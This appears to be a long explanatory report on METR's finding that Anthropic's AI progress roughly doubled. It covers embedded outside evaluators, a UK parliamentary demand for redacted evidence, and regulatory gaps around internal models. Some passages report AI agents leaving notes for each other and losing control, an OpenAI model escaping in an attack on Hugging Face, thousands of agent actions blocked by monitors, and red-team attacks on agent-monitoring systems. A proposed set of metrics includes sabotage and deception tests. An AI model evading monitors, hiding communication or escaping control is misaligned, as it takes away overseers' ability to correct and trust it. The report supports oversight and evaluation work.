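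The ratio is sensitive to the earlier rate. The same 19 points would give a ratio of 2.4 if the true earlier rate were 8 points a year, but 1.6 if it were 12. METR thinks the estimate might be too high, partly because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models gave an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR could include more internal models. An outsider would have had to wait for Anthropic to release those models, or at least publish their scores.

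Saturated benchmarks are another source of error. If Anthropic's index uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch's, a rise from 97% to 98% on a benchmark raises a model's estimated capability about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. A few lucky answers can therefore noticeably change the estimate for a model that scores near the top, as the newest models do.

The 95% interval covers only noise and assumes that METR analysed the data the right way. Other reasonable analyses gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, all of which show some acceleration, though at 1.1 it would hardly matter.

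The figure of 1.4 for all developers is the hardest to explain. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 overstates the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores could be distorting the comparison.

A third explanation is that OpenAI's pace had already doubled during METR's baseline period, according to nostalgebraist's analysis. Including OpenAI's models would then raise the earlier rate and lower the measured acceleration. Both numbers could be correct, with the industry accelerating by 1.4 times and Anthropic, which sped up later, by 1.9 times.

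METR used judgement, rather than a formula that others could rerun, to estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, but thought that other factors not involving AI, such as a change in training methods, had probably contributed in late 2025. It judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by the time of the assessment.

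One way to interpret the 80% is as a share of the extra speed. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI's total effect is probably somewhat larger, because staff were already using AI to write code during the baseline period and METR's comparison doesn't count that earlier help.

METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits with a large speed-up, since AI can save people a lot of time without replacing them. It also means the doubling came before the kind of automation most likely to cause a takeoff. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

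According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast, which implies that at least one didn't. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to make sense of it. A government that obtained this evidence would have better information than the public but would still need people able to interpret it.

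### Why staff can report twelvefold gains when progress only doubles

METR's estimate of 2 is for how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so it does not contradict the October polls, in which Anthropic staff estimated a speed-up of about 12 in their own work.

Ryan Greenblatt's formula accounts for the limits that computing power puts on research. Under this formula, even a genuine twelvefold uplift for researchers would make algorithmic progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. Overall progress would be 2/3 × 3.9 + 1/3, or about 2.9, times as fast, which is close to the top of METR's range.

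Timing could explain much of the remaining gap. In October, staff answered a question about their best model, but METR's trend covers the previous twelve months, and for much of that time they had weaker models. In April, staff had reported an uplift of 4, which gives an overall pace of 1.8 by the same formula. If the pace was 1.8 in April and 2.9 in October, a trend over the whole year could average about 2.

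This doesn't confirm the staff's number. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 5.3 is enough to double progress, so staff could also be overestimating their gains by a factor of more than two. The polls and the index are too imprecise to contradict each other.

### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

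Six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions about Claude's safety without an Anthropic veto. However, the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

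This was a real change from the older terms, which let Anthropic block an entire review. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under those older terms five days later, and Anthropic didn't block or redact anything. METR has now worked under several kinds of agreement.

| Work by METR in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's rights over publication |
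|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models with raw reasoning; private information about their use and monitoring | Approve the release of its own private facts; leave silently before doing so |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, for ten business days | Review and edit the text, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part |
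| Assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Access close to an employee's | Require some redactions, but no veto |

An evaluator who stays at a company can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions about them and talk to staff directly. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's internal repositories could have found the notes in that time, but might not have looked.

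Shorter visits have already produced useful results. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but that METR hasn't verified this. Access from inside is especially valuable for this kind of test because an attack on a monitoring system either works or fails, whereas how much AI has accelerated research is a matter of interpretation even with the company's data.

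Giving outside evaluators access also increases the number of people who could leak secrets or have them stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with confidential material from several AI companies would be an attractive target.

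### Who pays, and who is independent

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But it still needs companies to give it access.

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another embedded evaluator in September, is in a different position because Anthropic is paying it. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, far more than METR has available.

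Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic probably wouldn't ruin it. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a damning report about a leading supplier might hurt its sales.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would be especially useful with several evaluators, who could run the same test and compare results. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

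### Can an invited evaluator oversee a company?

Amodei cited banking when he announced the plan, since government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly wrong, because a bank supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it wants. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and isn't meaningfully independent.

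Gyges's evidence on independence comes largely from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would usually have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they audited. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it had to follow similar rules.

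The shortage of people looks easier to fix than the other problems. Six employees can't follow everything at a company like Anthropic, but METR has money to hire more, and Accenture can add others. The social ties are harder to avoid, because most people able to judge frontier research come from a small field where many know each other. A government could insist on stricter rules but might find few qualified people who met them.

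METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design and some of its decisions. It still stood by its conclusions. It wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessment, with clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

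METR's principles for working with companies partly address the problem. They let METR disclose that a company has redacted a report and whether the conclusions depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this right in its November report on Anthropic. It also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is close to what Gyges fears.

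*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a different defence. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. She thinks outside investigators should behave more like scientists and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy practices that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the investigators did a good job.

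That last benefit is a partial answer to Gyges. If readers can see the evidence, it matters less whether an evaluator has friends at the company. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR explained its methods in an appendix, although it left out the instructions it had given to AI models in its analysis. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

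METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't meet that standard. Readers can examine the estimate of 1.9 and the reasons to doubt it, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the overall conclusion, so METR's independence matters. The conclusion wasn't a very hard test of that independence. Brinsa points out that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already named the acceleration as his first concern in September, so METR was mostly confirming what he had said. METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold by July was less convenient for the company, and was in tension with the August risk report. A harder test would be a finding that could delay a profitable release.

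Gyges is right that this arrangement isn't oversight in the way bank supervision is, because METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, even to let it stay. But METR can still produce evidence that no regulator has. Companies could make that evidence more trustworthy without waiting for a law by agreeing that evaluators may always announce when a company ends or narrows their access. The public knows about the computing check that Anthropic dropped because METR was free to mention it. Under the terms of the spring pilot, a company could have withdrawn entirely without the public learning that it had taken part.

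## Deciding who may see confidential evidence

In November METR told the public that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but had to leave out most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Three weeks later a committee of British MPs asked to see that evidence, and Anthropic refused. Both sides agree that METR's findings are serious but disagree about who should be able to check them.

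### The committee's two requests

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, first wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the full text, or the redacted material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction. The redacted material included indicators of algorithmic progress, analyses of what limits the company's development, and projections of how future models will perform. Legislators would want this evidence to judge whether the speed-up will continue.

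Anthropic replied on 4 December, the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company wouldn't provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White gave one reason for all the redactions instead of a reason for each, so the committee learned little that METR hadn't already published.

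Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. Anthropic had not publicly replied by 5 December.

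The second request is harder to refuse than the first, because giving the Westminster committee a confidential copy would help a rival only if somebody leaked it. To refuse the request, Anthropic would have to argue that it can't trust the committee with the report, or give a reason unrelated to rivals.

White also stressed in the letter how much Anthropic valued its work with Britain's AI Security Institute. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company had declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

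### Can Parliament compel a foreign company?

Byrne doesn't threaten Anthropic with anything in his second letter. Commons select committees can order people to attend and to produce documents, but they can't punish anyone who refuses. They can only ask the whole House to declare the person in contempt, and the House hasn't fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 it only admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, for refusing to appear before a committee.

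Committees also can't use these powers outside Britain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to give evidence to a Commons committee, which could only warn that it would summon him the next time he entered the country. Anthropic has staff in Britain, so Byrne's committee could summon White. But White may not have a copy of the report, and the committee can't search Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

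Later in 2018 the same committee did obtain internal Facebook documents. The founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook had them with him on a visit to London, and Parliament sent an official to his hotel to demand them. A California court had sealed the documents, but the committee published about 250 pages of them. The episode shows that a committee can get a foreign company's papers when someone brings them into the country. It also shows that the committee might not keep them secret, and companies have remembered such cases for good reason.

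More often, a company that refuses a committee suffers only bad publicity. MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025) reports that the Commons science committee asked TikTok whether it could keep users safe with fewer British safety staff. TikTok's answer didn't include its data or risk assessment, and the committee published the letter and complained.

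### The case for withholding

Anthropic's argument is only partly selfish, because anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has a reason to stop research methods from spreading. A full explanation of why a company's research sped up would have to describe the methods that worked. Even without the code, a rival would save money by learning which approaches succeed or which shortage is holding the leader back.

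A leaked method that halves the computing needed for a given result could help a developer that hadn't already found it close much of the gap between open and closed models. The AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, halving the computing needed equals between four and five months of progress (log 2 ÷ log 6, or 0.39 of a year).

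Redaction rights also make it easier for companies to agree to an assessment. Even with the right to redact, Anthropic could still decline individual requests from METR, as Brinsa notes. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would probably have shown METR much less, and the public might not have learned that progress had doubled.

Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. Faisal reports that Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, so leaked projections of its future models could now move its share price as well as help its rivals.

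The weakness in this argument is that almost any fact about how a leading company works could help another company, and Anthropic decides which facts are too helpful to share. It can also change its mind. In December it disclosed its pretraining loss curve and some facts about its training compute despite the competitive disadvantage, so it evidently accepts some commercial harm when it sees a good enough reason.

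### What the redactions cost

METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded in a post on X that the redactions made the work harder to check.

In METR's earlier work, missing evidence had mattered less or in different ways.

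| METR's work | What the public could not see | What METR said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI; longer extracts of the model's reasoning; some background on an interim report | No effect on the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, early 2026 | Private facts that the companies did not approve for publication | Nothing more that was important to the conclusions, except where noted |
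| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Internal tests, monitoring data and the full survey | METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out |
| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement |

Sato listed the GPT-5 redactions in a post for METR on the forum LessWrong, so readers could see how minor they were. The February case is less reassuring because Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that it had only summarised, although it didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. A report can therefore be impossible to check even if nothing in it is redacted.

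White mentions in the letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal "speed limit on recursive self-improvement", a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. Parliament can't sensibly set such a limit without knowing the current speed, and a regulator couldn't enforce it without measuring the speed inside each company. Both would need much of the evidence that Anthropic removed, so the proposal would require the company to share that evidence with somebody in government.

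### Cotra's three arguments for publishing

In September, before METR's assessment came out, Cotra made a broader case for publishing evidence. She was writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, and thought companies and governments couldn't yet agree on safety standards because they lacked a shared understanding of what each company does and how well it works.

She first argues that companies need to learn from each other. Private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward, and she says attempts to organise them have been very difficult. Researchers therefore learn about other companies' safety work mostly from published papers, system cards and risk reports. These rarely contain enough detail for another company to reproduce a method and test whether it works on its own models.

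Scientists outside the industry also need evidence to take part in the debate. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from rapid progress than companies' employees do. Cotra expects standards written with these scientists' help to make quite different trade-offs between safety and speed.

Cotra's third argument is that a norm of publishing methods and evidence would expose weak evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose an evaluator because it is friendly. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

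Her arguments are much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about algorithms. Her first argument seems to clash directly with Anthropic's, because she wants competitors to read the details and copy them, and Anthropic redacted its details to prevent that. But a competitor that copies a better way to catch misbehaving AI agents makes everyone safer, whereas one that copies a more efficient training method speeds up progress further.

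Some evidence falls into both categories. An analysis of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research would help a government estimate how soon a takeoff could happen, but it would also show a rival which bottlenecks to remove. The practical options for such evidence lie between publishing it and hiding it completely.

### A public summary with a list of what is missing

The mildest option is to list the important evidence an evaluator can and can't discuss, as METR did in a table in its November assessment. Readers then know that the confidential evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, and a committee can use the list to ask for one specific item instead of the whole report.

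This protects the details but gives readers no way to check the conclusions. METR also found some redactions hard to describe in the list without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Expiry dates would improve such lists. Research methods lose much of their commercial value as other developers discover them or find better ones, so a company could agree to release each item after, say, 18 months unless it gave a new reason to keep it secret. The release would come too late to warn anyone about a fast takeoff, but it would let others check whether the evaluator had judged the evidence well. An evaluator who expects that check has a reason to be careful.

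### A confidential copy for the government

The second option is to show everything to a public body that must keep it secret. The EU already does this with Model Reports, and companies can't remove trade secrets from them. California receives confidential summaries of the risks of internal models. Officials can act on the material, and rivals don't see it unless it leaks.

If MPs see the evidence in confidence, the public still can't check anything. MPs with a few generalist staff would also struggle to interpret evidence that left even METR's and Anthropic's researchers unsure, and they couldn't quote it in a debate or in their report.

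Byrne's committee could deal with part of this by asking the AI Security Institute to read the report and answer the committee's questions. The institute's staff already work with confidential models and have the technical knowledge that MPs lack. The committee would then rely on the institute's judgement as well as METR's, but it would gain a second opinion from people Anthropic didn't choose. Parliament already handles secrets through its Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are subject to the Official Secrets Act. A similar arrangement for AI would address the fear that MPs might publish what they receive, but it would limit what they could tell voters.

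### A trusted intermediary

A company can also let an independent organisation read everything and report on whether the public version is fair. METR has done this for Anthropic since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR added a synopsis of the redactions to its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of any other company's.

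A company that shows evidence to an intermediary instead of the public still has to trust the intermediary's security. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions. It sorts information into six levels of secrecy, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers working on a model see its output. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions. METR also warns staff about betting on public prediction markets, because an informed bet can reveal confidential information.

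In August, METR (2026) disclosed that some sensitive output from AI models had accidentally ended up in a database that outsiders could have reached through a software bug. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers who probed its systems in May had discovered the bug. In March, someone stole METR's access key and spent about $600,000 worth of free credits on public models over three weeks before METR noticed.

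Discretion also has a downside for the public. Under METR's policy, staff should base comments about AI companies only on public information, and avoid blanket statements, such as that no company is close to a certain capability, except in official communications. This is sensible, since such a remark could reveal what METR has seen. But staff may see a public argument based on a false assumption and be unable to correct it.

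### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography offers some ways to check a claim about a document without reading it. The simplest is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. Anthropic could publish the fingerprint of METR's unredacted report today at almost no cost. If it then gave the report to a public inquiry in 2028, the inquiry could confirm that nobody had altered the text in between.

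A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a hidden file meets a stated condition without revealing anything else about the file. Anthropic could publish the fingerprint of a list of its internal models' scores and dates, then prove that a line fitted to the scores after October 2025 rises at least 1.5 times as steeply as a line fitted to the earlier scores. Readers wouldn't learn any model's score. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, uses such proofs to check payments while hiding the amounts, and researchers have built them for the calculations of small AI models. No AI company is known to have used one to support a claim about its rate of progress.

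These proofs guarantee only the arithmetic, so a company could enter false scores and still produce a valid proof. An evaluator inside the company could prevent that by checking where the scores came from and then digitally signing the fingerprint, but readers would again have to trust the evaluator. The proofs also cannot cover interviews with researchers or an evaluator's judgement about what caused a speed-up, and METR's main conclusions depend on both. Few people doubt METR's arithmetic, so the proofs would resolve only the least important part of the dispute.

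### Would companies stop looking for bad news?

Under all of these options except the purely voluntary ones, a company that has to disclose bad results may prefer not to run the tests that could produce them. Mulani and Whittlestone raised this problem with their own UK plan in 2023. METR also acknowledged it in a June 2025 note on what companies should share, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR suggested that companies could share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

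Suppose that a test is worth $6 million to a company because the result would help it improve its safeguards. The test has a 20% chance of a bad result, and publishing one would cost the company $50 million in lost business. The expected cost is $10 million, so the company skips the test. If the company had to show the result only to a regulator, and a bad result then cost it $20 million, the expected cost would fall to $4 million and the test would be worth running.

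The law can also make skipping the test expensive. In the example with full publication, running the test leaves the company $4 million worse off on average, so a $5 million fine for not running it would change the decision if the company were certain to be fined. The EU code takes this approach by fixing which risks signatories must assess. SB 53 sets no such minimum for internal models, so a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

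Another reply is to protect those who report problems. In the United States, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. Regulators give up some punishments in exchange for reports they would otherwise never see. A similar rule for AI companies would have to exclude deliberate violations, as the aviation rule does.

The worry is also weaker for some indicators than others. A company can't plan its business without tracking its computing, its spending and how well its new models perform, so it would keep measuring these even if it had to report them. But it doesn't need to survey its staff about how much AI speeds them up, or interview researchers about what caused a breakthrough. A badly designed duty would be most likely to discourage these studies, which are among the few sources of evidence on how much of AI's progress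 is due to AI.

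## Working out what only the companies know

The sources open to a government are public benchmarks, company reports, its own tests, the filings that California and the EU require, and the work of evaluators such as METR. Even a government that used all of them would have poor figures, or none, for six things: the models that companies haven't released, their gains in training efficiency, how they divide their computing power, how much of the research AI does, most of their incidents, and their own forecasts. Companies keep some of this information private, but some of it isn't known to anyone.

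### Six hidden quantities

Companies have more models than they talk about. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Many were presumably variants of one another, but outsiders learned the number only because of the leak.

To judge the pace of progress, an observer most needs to know when a company's staff got access to a model. METR had these dates for Anthropic. Brinsa explains that knowing when most employees got access lets an observer put a model that never goes on sale on the same timeline as the public ones. Brinsa also reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so even METR relied on Anthropic for their scores.

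Anthropic also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and the gap here could be enormous. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year. Cotra inferred from METR's findings that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. If Anthropic used to improve at the sixfold rate, its efficiency would now be rising 36-fold (6²) to 216-fold (6³) a year. The upper figure is hard to believe, but outsiders have no data to show which step is wrong.

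Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Anthropic published figures on how it divided its computing in 2026, but they cover only one week, 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The division would look quite different in a week during a big training run than in a week between two runs. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so a small share of computing doesn't necessarily mean little effort on safety.

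Anthropic claims that Claude leads 26% of its research, up from less than 1% in February, and IT之家 describes how the company measured this. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people), and none reached level 5.

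The growth is striking even if the level is wrong, which it could easily be. Claude graded its own contribution, and the sample came from written records, which miss much of what people do in their heads or in conversation and so may make AI's share look larger than it is. OpenAI's published measures, as Bodkin and colleagues list them, don't include a comparable share.

The evidence on incidents is more lopsided. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI admitted only under investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Anthropic has published some statistics about its monitoring. One system checks what agents are about to do, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to a person.

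Most of those blocked actions were surely trivial or false alarms, but if one in a thousand was serious, Anthropic's agents made about 20 serious attempts in August. SB 53 would generally not have required Anthropic to report them, because a blocked action hurts nobody.

Forecasts are the best-hidden item on the list. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. Anthropic clearly takes its forecasts seriously, since it told investors that its safety threshold applied because of what it expected from future models. Outsiders don't have the forecast scores, so they can't estimate how far these private forecasts differ from public ones.

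### How far ahead is a hidden model?

An outsider can estimate the lead that a company gains by holding models back:

hidden lead = rate of progress × time between internal use and release

The ECI is rising 14 points a year, so a company that uses each model for three months before release is 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 points ahead of the public record. At 1.9 times that rate, which is METR's figure for Anthropic, the lead is about 6.7 points. The top two public models in early November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, were five points apart, so a three-month delay could hide a difference about that large.

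The formula assumes steady progress, a constant delay, and a model that doesn't change between its first internal use and its release. The higher figure also mixes two scales. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, using Anthropic's version of the index, while the 14 points come from Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry, which already includes some of Anthropic's faster period. METR's ratio for all developers, 1.4, gives a lead of 4.9 points.

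The rate can also go out of date. Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, and anyone still using the earlier rate would estimate the lead at about half its true size.

The lead also changes in steps, because new models arrive at intervals. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and releases each one three months later. When staff get a new model, the best public one is four months older, so the lead is 4.7 points. A month later the company releases the next model, and the lead falls to 2.3 points until staff get another. The average is still 3.5, but an official who needs to know the lead today could find it about a third higher or lower than that.

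The assumption of steady progress can be badly wrong, as it was for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the company made more than eight months' worth of ordinary progress in the two months between releasing Opus 4.6 and announcing Mythos Preview. At 14 points a year, eight months of progress is 9.3 points. The day before the announcement, Anthropic's lead over its own public models was therefore more than two and a half times the 3.5 points in the example.

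The same essay converts the jump into a rise in time horizon from about 12 hours to 87. METR couldn't measure reliably beyond 16 hours, so the 87 is an extrapolation. But that figure isn't absurd, because Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

Outsiders rarely learn exactly how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. AI Frontiers says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, but gives no dates. Outsiders can usually prove only that a model existed on one date and was still unreleased on a later one.

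| Model | What outsiders know | Shortest likely delay | Lead at 14 points a year | Lead at 1.9 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model that won gold at the 2025 mathematics olympiad | It competed in July; in late August its release was still months away | 3 months | 3.5 | Does not apply to 2025 |
| The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack | Agents left notes in early May; the attack came in July | 2 months, if it was the same model throughout | 2.3 | 4.4, if OpenAI had sped up as much as Anthropic |
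| Anthropic's Model 2 | It appeared in a report covering the period to 15 July; it was still unreleased on 14 August | 1 month | 1.2 | 2.2 |

All three delays are minimums, so the leads are minimums too, apart from errors in the rate. The three models are also an odd sample, because outsiders heard about one when it won a medal, one when it escaped and one through a voluntary report. A company could replace this guesswork by publishing the date on which most staff got each internal model and the model's score on a public index, neither of which would show a rival how to build it.

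### Why the laws miss internal models

None of the delays in the table came to light through a routine legal filing. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examined how four legal frameworks treat models that only a company's own staff use. It found three kinds of gap in each, which explain why regulators see so little. The scope of the rules is unclear, so a company may be able to argue that they don't apply. Companies assess a model at certain moments, but an internal model can change every day. Regulators also can't find out for themselves which models exist.

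| Framework | Unclear scope | Assessments that miss changes | What the regulator can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Whether purely internal use always counts | The company judges whether a change is big enough for an update | What an internal model can do; the detailed report is due at market release |
| California's SB 53 | No definition of "extensive" internal use | Quarterly summaries; the company sets the criteria for updates in between | Which companies the law covers; the data behind the summaries |
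| New York's RAISE Act | The same, and the act covers only models with a link to New York | The same | Which models the registered companies have |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The ban on deploying a model without complying covers only release outside the company | Annual updates; the bill treats deployment as a single event | Which companies to ask |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company is expected to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a frontier model extensively inside the company. Neither law specifies whether "extensively" depends on the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results. A research team could start with a few experiments and end up depending on the model without anyone deciding to use it extensively.

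Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, though no single change was large enough to meet the company's own criteria for disclosure. The company can also split one assessed model into several variants that develop differently.

The lack of information is worst under the federal bill. The Department of Energy could demand a company's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), but officials would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about. New York partly solves this by making large developers register and renew every two years, but the register names the companies and not their models. New York's act also lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, who may be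 the only people able to reveal a hidden model.

Kwon and Casper are more confident than some lawyers that the EU's law reaches internal models. They point to Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, which counts a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Staff can't do much with a model until somebody connects it to the company's tools and code, so most internal models in regular use would qualify. If a court agreed, a company might owe the AI Office a full Model Report as soon as its staff began relying on a model. Kwon and Casper don't go that far, and expect the Office to receive mainly the company's general safety framework.

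Their study analyses legal texts, so it doesn't show that any company has exploited these gaps. It was also published before the EU sent its first requests for information. Their suggested remedies include applying the rules when a model does certain kinds of work, such as work the company depends on, or when the company has used a set amount of computing to run the model. A company would find it harder to dispute a computing threshold than the word "extensively", but the regulator would need the company's computing records.

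### Fourteen things to measure

Those records are among the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026. The table gives a way to compute each metric and the ways it could most easily mislead, including some that their paper doesn't mention.

| Metric | How to compute it | How it could mislead | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Have models write research code, repeat published studies or choose ideas to test | Test questions leak into training; companies omit weak results | Companies, outside testers |
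| Comparison with people | Give the same tasks to people, to AI, and to both together | The choice of tasks or people decides the result | Companies, outside researchers |
| Tests of oversight | Tell an AI to sabotage research in a copy of the company's systems; count how often it gets caught | The attacks are too easy | Companies, invited testers |
| Misalignment tests | Count how often a model cheats, deceives or sabotages in simulated research | The model recognises the test | Companies, outside testers |
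| Computing efficiency | Find how much less computing a fixed score takes than a year ago | The company picks a flattering or modest benchmark | Companies |
| Staff views | Ask researchers how much AI speeds up each kind of task | Leading questions; poor self-knowledge | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Ask staff what AI contributed each time they approve, say, a training run | Staff play down AI's role to protect their reputations | Companies, for governments in confidence |
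| Researchers' use of time | Have software sort what is on researchers' screens into activities | Thinking away from the screen doesn't count | Companies, with outsiders' software |
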